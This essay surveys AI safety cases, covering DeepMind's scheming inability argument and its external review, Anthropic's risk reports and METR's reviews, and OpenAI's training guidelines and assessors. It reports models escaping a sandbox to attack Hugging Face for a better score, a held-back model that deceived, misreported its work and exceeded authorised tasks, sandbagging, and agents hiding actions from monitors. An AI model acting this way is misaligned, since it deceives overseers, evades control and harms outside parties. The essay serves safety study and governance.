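In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument and examines it in detail.

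The argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and the circumstances in which it is running.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind doesn't have to show that Gemini's aims are good, which would be much harder.

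DeepMind supported the high standard for stealth by comparing the model with an employee. It reasoned that companies' ordinary checks have stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. If a company checks an AI model's work at least as well, the model would need the same skill to get away with either. DeepMind considered how a model might do damage by sabotaging code, research or decisions.

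To show that Gemini lacked the abilities needed for scheming, DeepMind tested it on tasks that stand in for real scheming. DeepMind compared the model's results on the stealth tasks with those of human testers. Other tasks measured whether the model would work out facts about its situation and use them to remove restrictions on itself. Gemini did not reliably succeed at either kind of task. DeepMind released the tests for others to use.

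DeepMind also published several doubts about its own argument. A model might work too fast for people to check, or have more opportunities to do damage than an employee. Commercial pressure might lead a company to check the model less carefully than it checks its staff. There were few human testers, and their results varied a lot. DeepMind still expected the argument to hold in the near future, and applied it to Gemini's immediate successors for four months.

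The situational awareness tests also support the claim that the model didn't fail other tests deliberately. A model that doesn't understand its situation is unlikely to realise that someone is testing it, so it has no reason to fail on purpose. But a more aware model could have deliberately failed the situational awareness tests too. DeepMind acknowledged that deliberate failure, or sandbagging, could have affected its results.

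### What the outside reviewers found

The six members of Barrett's review team each worked about one day a week for three months, which adds up to about four months of one person's time. They searched for defeaters using Assurance 2.0, the strict method Bloomfield had helped develop.

They challenged the comparison with employees by looking for cases in which people had caused enormous losses despite ordinary checks. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, causing losses of more than $460 million. In each case, one bad change got past the usual checks and into a powerful system without anyone needing exceptional stealth.

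Whether these examples refute DeepMind's premise depends on what counts as severe harm, which its paper did not define. In another paper, DeepMind described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide the threshold. For their review, Barrett and colleagues defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The CrowdStrike incident meets that definition, but Knight Capital's does not, because the company lost less than $500 million. It is doubtful that either incident fits DeepMind's description.

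DeepMind could also fairly reply that both incidents were accidents, whereas its argument is about scheming. But if an accidental fault can get past the checks, a deliberate one that looks like an accident might too. DeepMind also made a broader claim in its diagram of the argument than in its text. In the diagram, it wrote that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", without mentioning scheming, so accidents do count against that wording.

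The review found several ways a model could do severe harm without stealth or situational awareness. For example, an employee might test it in a poorly isolated environment that gave it access to real systems. Barrett and colleagues considered this moderately plausible without additional protection. A related dispute arose later in 2026, after Claude models hacked outside organisations. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin that Anthropic told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that these incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". If misconfiguration was the cause, proof that Claude couldn't scheme would not have prevented the incidents.

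DeepMind mainly tested the model in isolation. But when an employee uses it, other software may supply instructions, documents, a memory and tools, and people may check the results. The reviewers described the whole system as eleven components, one of which was the model. A model that can't work out its situation may not need to if someone has given it a document that explains that situation. DeepMind also didn't specify whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search.

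Barrett and colleagues rated the evidence on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. For both abilities, they found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did not reliably show the ability in DeepMind's tests. The safety case needs the broader claim that Gemini lacked the ability in real use, but they found only weak support for that. They did not publish numerical estimates, because the results overlapped and the probabilities would have been highly subjective. They would also have preferred DeepMind to show that Gemini lacked both abilities, so that the conclusion did not depend on only one.

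Another objection was that the argument depends on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which AI developers are trying to improve. An AI agent is more useful if it understands its situation or can plan creatively. DeepMind's four-month limit partly accounts for this, but the reviewers wanted DeepMind to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate the argument sooner.

The reviewers applied the standard for deciding whether to put a potentially dangerous system into use, though they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to make such a decision. The documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the argument, which may still have been mainly research. If so, objecting that the main claim refers to "AI model X in deployment Y" seems harsh, since a research paper can reasonably offer a template. The weak evidence for the broad claim is a problem in either case.

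Barrett and colleagues praised the release of the tests and found the argument unusually explicit about its structure and possible weaknesses. They attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular, and worried that public criticism might discourage developers from publishing safety cases. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The two sides had no extended exchange, so the review doesn't show how well DeepMind could answer these objections.

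### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published a series of reports that combine all three kinds of argument. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models Anthropic had released by summer 2025 would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

In its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a claim about what the model was unable to do to support a claim about what it would choose to do. Anthropic argued that the model's behaviour in an alignment assessment showed no coherent, dangerous aims, and that the model was not capable of undermining the assessment. That inability makes good behaviour in the assessment stronger evidence of good aims. If a later model is better at deception, its good behaviour in tests will be weaker evidence.

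The newest company-wide report is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, which is 186 pages long. Its argument about misalignment has eight main claims. Anthropic begins with inability, claiming that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then turns to choice, claiming that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, that severe misalignment across most of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations should do little harm.

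Anthropic also claims that safeguards are "likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or situation-specific misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to do so for unknown misalignment that affects most of what the model does. Its remaining claims are that it has considered enough possible threats, and that there is little risk that somebody has deliberately made a model misaligned.

The safeguards look weakest against the kind of misalignment that Anthropic considers least likely, so the safety argument depends heavily on the claim that this kind is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports the claim with its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. It concludes from two of these that the misalignment is "unlikely", and from the other two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Together, these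 weaker conclusions can support the stronger one, but only if they are reasonably independent and each is sound.

Suppose, for illustration, that the other evidence leaves a 20 per cent chance that a model has severe hidden misalignment. If the assessment catches four out of five such models and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5 per cent. If it catches only one in ten, because most misaligned models recognise the tests and behave well, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 18 per cent. The limitations Anthropic lists for its argument include the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes, hidden capabilities, and sudden changes in larger models.

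Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It is encouraging that the incidents changed the estimate, although a reader can't tell from these labels whether the risk doubled or rose tenfold. Anthropic also disclosed that it had no plan to release a more powerful model, known as Model 2. That decision reduces the risk less than it might seem to, because Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely to come from use of its models outside the company than from use inside it.

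The August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. The review may have been useful for finding flaws, but Claude's approval is weak evidence because the assessment has to establish, among other things, that Claude can be trusted.

### How METR checked them

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the pilot. Unlike the team that examined DeepMind's argument, it has often had access to private information. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of the report on Opus 4.6, for example, for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts.

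In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They called the review "relatively lightweight" because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to remove any part of the review or veto its publication. It removed nothing, and METR did not change any of its conclusions during that process. In an article heading, thezvi summarized METR's position as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low.

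The newest review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared on 5 November. This time METR saw a private version of the August report and much other unpublished data. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The disagreement is serious even though both sides consider the risk low, because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the risk is high.

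METR also reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot, which made METR's work harder for others to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies develop AI faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

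An outside reviewer therefore tends to have either full freedom to publish or good access to the evidence. Barrett and colleagues could publish whatever they liked about DeepMind, but had to guess how it supervised its models. METR had much better evidence about Anthropic, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of material they can't see. METR reduces this problem by disclosing whether its findings depend significantly on redacted information. For claims about safeguards, access is probably more valuable than freedom to publish, because nobody could have discovered from a published argument that the filters were off for contractors.

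### Making the claims easier to check

Some of the dispute over DeepMind's argument arose because its main claim was vague. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, by Sung Une Lee and colleagues, offers templates for writing such claims more precisely. A developer can claim that a system is safe outright, or that it is no more dangerous than another system, which is a claim about marginal risk. The developer can also limit the claim to certain conditions, such as text-only use by authorised employees, or base it on something the system can't or won't do.

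For that last type of claim, Lee and colleagues distinguish limits within the model from limits imposed from outside. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests creates a limit within it, while a separate filter that blocks those requests is an outside limit. A user may see the same refusal in both cases, but the developer needs different evidence for each. Retraining the model could remove the trained refusals without affecting the filter.

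Lee and colleagues also distinguish seven kinds of evidence. The examples here show how they might apply to a general-purpose model:

| Kind of evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Empirical | DeepMind's tests of stealth |
| Comparative | Human testers' results on the same tasks |
| Expert-derived | Anthropic's survey of its staff |
| Operational | Records of incidents after release |
| Model-based | A calculation of how often several safeguards would fail together |
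| Formal | A proof that a piece of software enforces its access rules |
| Mechanistic | A study of how the network produces a certain answer |

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies published by August 2025 and found that safety cases for AI most often made conditional claims supported by empirical evidence. The cases often claimed that a system was no worse than another without showing that the other was safe, or set no numerical limit on failures. Many did not explain how independent, complete or recent their evidence was. At most 10 per cent of the studies linked the claims to monitoring and decisions after release. The proposed templates require the developer to state any comparison or threshold, the standard for the evidence and the changes that should trigger a new review.

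DeepMind's claim might then read, "Until September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause more than $1 billion of damage by scheming when DeepMind's own staff use it with the listed tools and checks." This invented wording would have made clear in advance that a loss the size of CrowdStrike's exceeds the limit but one the size of Knight Capital's does not. A reviewer would also know whose use to examine and when the claim expired. The evidence would be no stronger, but the reviewer could ask for what was missing, starting with tests of the model with those tools and records of how often the checks catch a serious fault.

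## Should an AI safety case cover the model, its training or its use?

Most safety cases for general-purpose models, including DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, start from a finished model. The developer tests it and argues from the results. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think these developers use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the method. In their view, a safety case should cover a system from its first design decisions until its owner retires it.

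They use aircraft engines as an example. An engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because the aircraft stayed in the air during a test. Manufacturers do test, for example, what a bird strike does to a propeller, but each test is one step in a much longer argument.

Early decisions also limit what anyone can fix later. Engineers can redesign a propeller blade if a bird breaks it. If a finished AI model contains information on how to make a biological weapon, its developer can train it to refuse requests for that information or add a filter, but the information stays in the model. Leaving dangerous documents out of the training data would give a different kind of protection, but the developer has to consider this before training begins.

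Feakins and colleagues also found steps that a safety engineer would question. In one published argument, no reasoning connects the evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Kelly had found the same fault in much older safety cases. Clymer and colleagues had suggested turning safety arguments into hard standards, which would bring back the prescriptive rules that safety cases were an alternative to.

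Some of this criticism is too harsh on Buhl and colleagues, who considered decisions to develop a system as well as decisions to deploy it, and counted design, training and fine-tuning as development. The criticism fits Clymer's team better, since they said they focused on deployment decisions. Researchers at Britain's AISI later built directly on the team's framework.

### An argument that starts before training

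Feakins and colleagues used Goal Structuring Notation to draw an example of the safety case they want. Its top-level claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. That claim could be false if the model helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or if it is deceptively aligned, meaning it behaves well while hiding different aims. For each risk, the argument needs separate evidence about development, release and the period after release.

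They also work through the weapons risk. The model can help with weapons because its training data include the relevant science, and there is too much data to remove all of that science. The developer uses people's ratings of the model's answers to train it to refuse. This works imperfectly, so the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Somebody then has to accept the residual risk, as well as the side effect that training on people's ratings can make a model flatter its users.

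This example is a good illustration of the record a developer should keep, but it is weak evidence for the York approach. Both safety measures correct a model that already has the dangerous knowledge, and the example includes no figures for how much risk they remove.

Feakins and colleagues are even less convincing on catastrophe. They note that even a negligible chance of human extinction seems to have infinite severity, and they suggest that ALARP eases the problem. But if the harm counted as infinite, no safety measure could cost grossly more than it was worth, so under ALARP the developer could never stop adding them. A regulator would first have to set a tolerable probability, as HSE did for accidents at large industrial sites.

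### Safety depends on where the model works

A safety case that goes back to the start of development still leaves out what happens when people use the model. Bloomfield and Rushby ask four questions about any AI system: what is the system, how good does it have to be, how should the possible harm affect the way people build it, and how much should we trust it?

They think AI developers answer the first question too narrowly. The American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but it judges software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. The first Ariane 5 rocket showed why, when it was destroyed by navigation software that had been safe on Ariane 4.

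On the second question, Bloomfield and Rushby complain that governments and companies have focused on the worst disasters without explaining how they chose these disasters. A small risk can also become intolerable when a system repeats it often enough. If a chatbot gives a billion answers a day and one in 10 million leads someone to take a dangerous dose of medicine, it will harm 100 people a day.

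Their answer to the third question is that a critical system needs a different design, because more effort with ordinary methods won't make it reliable enough. One option is a guard, a simple and thoroughly checked component that blocks dangerous actions whatever the AI recommends. Reactor operators similarly keep a few temperatures, pressures and flows within limits without modelling every detail of the core. A guard is easier to build for an AI system that controls a pump than for one that gives advice, because no simple measurement separates harmful advice from good advice.

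They think that red teams and random tests give very low confidence, and that researchers lack theories for getting "from something measured to something useful". DeepMind's reviewers faced this problem when they had to judge Gemini's abilities in real use.

### Joining the model's case to the application's

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls work on the general-purpose model "upstream" and work on a particular application "downstream". Its example is a humanoid robot. In a care home it needs to limit its force, because it touches frail people who may move unpredictably. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach it.

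The two kinds of work also involve very different failure rates. In upstream tests, tens of per cent of attempts to trick a model past its safeguards may succeed, while a downstream engineer may need a failure rate of one in a million. Suppose a trick works one time in ten, and an application adds checks that each miss one attack in ten. If the checks are independent, five are enough to reach one in a million. But if they all run on adapted versions of the same model, one prompt may get past every check, which would be a common-cause failure. McDermid and colleagues warn that two apparently different models may also share weaknesses if they were trained on the same data.

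McDermid and colleagues suggest, as a research idea, that upstream developers describe the general ways in which their models fail, so that downstream engineers can use the descriptions like guide words in a hazard and operability study. For example, models can fail in conditions unlike their training data. A team that wanted to use a French driving system in Germany could then ask which road signs differ, whether signs that look the same have the same meaning, and whether they are the same size, since a camera has to be closer to read a smaller sign. Nobody yet has a good list of guide words for general-purpose models.

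Habli and other York researchers combine several arguments in an overall design they call the BIG argument, short for balanced, integrated and grounded. "Grounded" means that it builds on established safety practice. One argument covers the general-purpose model's capabilities and safeguards, and another covers any version adapted for a particular purpose. A third covers the whole system around the model, including monitoring and human control. A fourth covers how to balance safety against fairness, privacy and other ethical aims.

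Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried out a combination of this kind. They imagined a company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write some of the code for its robots, which work alongside people. They studied the danger that the agent might scheme, so they used DeepMind's argument about scheming as one component of RobotCorp's safety case.

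Timing caused some of the difficulty, because they had to consider how long RobotCorp would take to respond after detecting a problem, whether the agent might become more capable while the claim was still in force, and what would happen to code in robots already delivered. DeepMind relied on its argument for only four months, but a factory robot may run for ten years. If someone discovers in the fifth month that the agent was scheming, RobotCorp can stop using the agent that day, but the robots it has already sold will still contain the agent's code.

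Barrett and colleagues also worry that a safety case could look coherent without anyone at the company understanding it, especially if AI wrote it. They propose that whoever approves the case should make a written claim to understand it, backed by tests of whether they can explain the argument, challenge it and predict what the system will do. The researchers have devised such tests but have not yet tried them on real managers.

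A real RobotCorp would benefit from a safety case for the model, but Barrett and colleagues report that frontier developers don't currently provide customers with one. Without it, RobotCorp would have to treat the agent as an untrusted programmer and rely on its own checks of the code.

### Why developers start with the model

Norled could name its ferry's route, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't specify just one use, because its customers may want help with poetry, tax returns or robot code. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this difficulty. They divide safety engineering into eight steps, and the first five, from describing the environment to checking that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, depend on knowing the application. They suggest that model developers study some representative applications in detail and leave the rest to the companies that build the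 applications.

McDermid and colleagues know from experience that a component is hard to assess before anyone has decided where it will go. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A car might have one at each wheel, one on the rear axle and two at the front, or motors at the rear only. Analysing every possible arrangement was more complicated than analysing one actual design, and a language model has far more possible uses.

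Some harms, though, hardly depend on the application. A model that can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon is dangerous wherever people can access it, and someone seeking such a weapon won't write a safety case for that use. Only the model's developer can address this danger in a safety case, so a model-level case is necessary even if every legitimate customer writes an excellent case for their own application.

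In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student among York's safety researchers, questions whether the usual method works for advanced AI. Engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. If they draw it too small, they miss risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too large, they have to answer for things they can't control. The boundary is hard to draw for an agent that writes its own tools or starts copies of itself, because part of the system doesn't exist yet. Long argues that such problems belong to agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason, and that safety engineers can't assume their methods will work until someone has made progress on these problems.

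Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more practical doubt. He thinks developers probably couldn't make high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI arrives soon. According to Feakins and colleagues, he also believes that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they distort what people believe, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, so his complaint applies to the kind of safety case that they also criticise.

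That is a fair answer about evidence, but it doesn't deal with the shortage of time. A case that covers a model's whole life takes more work than a report on its tests. If developers can't finish it before the planned release, they have to delay the release or write a case with little substance, as the Nimrod teams did. When time is short, a report that openly estimates a risk, as Anthropic's do, may be more useful than a document that claims high assurance without support.

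### A failure before release

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse. According to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, but they found a way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face to get a better score.

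Even a thorough safety case for releasing the new model would not have covered this harm, because it happened during a test that could have supplied evidence for that case. The test needed its own safety argument. The test relied on the assumption that the models could not reach the internet, which was false.

Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, objected to calling the models "rogue", since OpenAI had given them the task and the access. She thought few people understood the limits of sandboxes. Her objection makes it easier to see the incident as an engineering failure, which engineers can deal with without first settling questions about the models' intentions.

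Containment matters even more in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts many tasks and learns to repeat what earns a reward. Suppose that, in a hypothetical training run of a million attempts, the model tries to get out of its sandbox in one attempt in 10,000, and the sandbox stops 99 per cent of those. On average, one escape would succeed, and the chance of at least one would be about 63 per cent. A monitor that catches nine out of ten escapes in time would cut this chance to about 10 per cent, provided that the fault in the sandbox hasn't also disabled the monitor. A real gap in containment appeared that September, when one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security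 overhaul* (2026).

### Safety cases for training runs

During that pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a developer should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because AI systems become more complex in new ways at each level of capability.

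The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical measures in OpenAI's initial guidelines. Under these guidelines, developers should check training tasks for ways to cheat and penalise models that exploit them. They should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this would block further progress. The software that scores a model's work should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide bad plans. Developers should also use models from the training run to attack their own sandboxes, and keep records that no agent can alter.

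Other guidelines concern managers. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, among other senior people, should each be able to veto a training run. The managers in charge of the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time, the run should pause automatically, as with the hydrogen ferry's stop rules.

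In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi welcomed the list but did not think following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He wanted an attempted escape to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That would make the record much more informative. In the invented training run above, the monitor's owner could learn from about 100 attempts instead of only about one escape.

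The security researcher Sean Heelan objected that OpenAI assumed the training had to happen and promised to minimize incidents. He thought it should first have had to guarantee that it would not interfere with anyone else's systems. Zvi thought some interference might be acceptable if the damage was limited and OpenAI paid for it, but he saw unlimited damage as very different. Heelan's position is closer to ordinary safety regulation. Norled could not have won the Norwegian Maritime Authority's approval by saying that sea trials were essential and promising to limit the size of any explosions.

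A company in a hurry may not be able to do all this. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he left. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* summarises an article in which he described OpenAI as rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He wanted AI companies to have the layers of protection and slow planning of a nuclear plant, so that one human error could not cause a disaster.

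The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. OpenAI has since described a wider process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), with three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during research, when it knows least about the model's aims, and more on alignment and other controls as the model gains access to the outside world. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. This process is much closer to what the York researchers asked for, although outsiders can read only the description, not the safety cases.

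### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's own tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. The model also went beyond the tasks people had authorised.

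The tests stopped a release, which is evidence that testing a finished model can be useful. But Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the same base model and train it further with rewards for the right behaviour. If the next version passes the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, it may have become more honest or only learned what the tests reward. To tell which, a reviewer needs to know why the first round of training produced a deceptive model. OpenAI said it would look for the root cause, and the successor's safety case should include the answer.

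### Outside assessors

On 16 November OpenAI agreed to let four organisations assess parts of its work from inside the company. It said the first assessments would complement its safety cases. Zvi sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

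Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims about whether models try to subvert the people in charge of them:

| Claim | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion. | Training |
| Demanding tests and red teams do not bring it out. | The finished model |
| Models have not attempted it when OpenAI's staff used them. | Use inside the company |
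| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. | Safeguards |

Together these four claims cover much more than DeepMind's argument did, and each makes up for a weakness in another. For instance, a model might hide its aims in a test, but it would be less likely to have such aims if training had never rewarded them. None of the claims covers what happens when customers use a model.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Several researchers told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the agreements fell well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. If an OpenAI employee who is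 not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation can go far. OpenAI replied that such assessments had no standards yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other staff, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements.

Zvi's most serious complaint was that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Anthropic's case shows why such checks are needed, because its filters existed but were not running for its contractors. But even limited access can reveal important faults. In October METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, reported a weakness that could have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

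### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, so the Act's duties can apply before a model is released.

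The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it may not fully cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face, in which one of the models was unreleased.

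OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies both laws. Its process covers models it has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where the risk is that a model gets round human oversight.

Florida's attorney general asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

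Neither the Californian law nor the European one requires a safety case by name. The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closest. A developer that signs it agrees to explain, in a report on each model, why the risks are acceptable and what could make that explanation stop being true. Unlike the operator of a North Sea platform, though, the developer doesn't have to wait for a regulator to accept the explanation.
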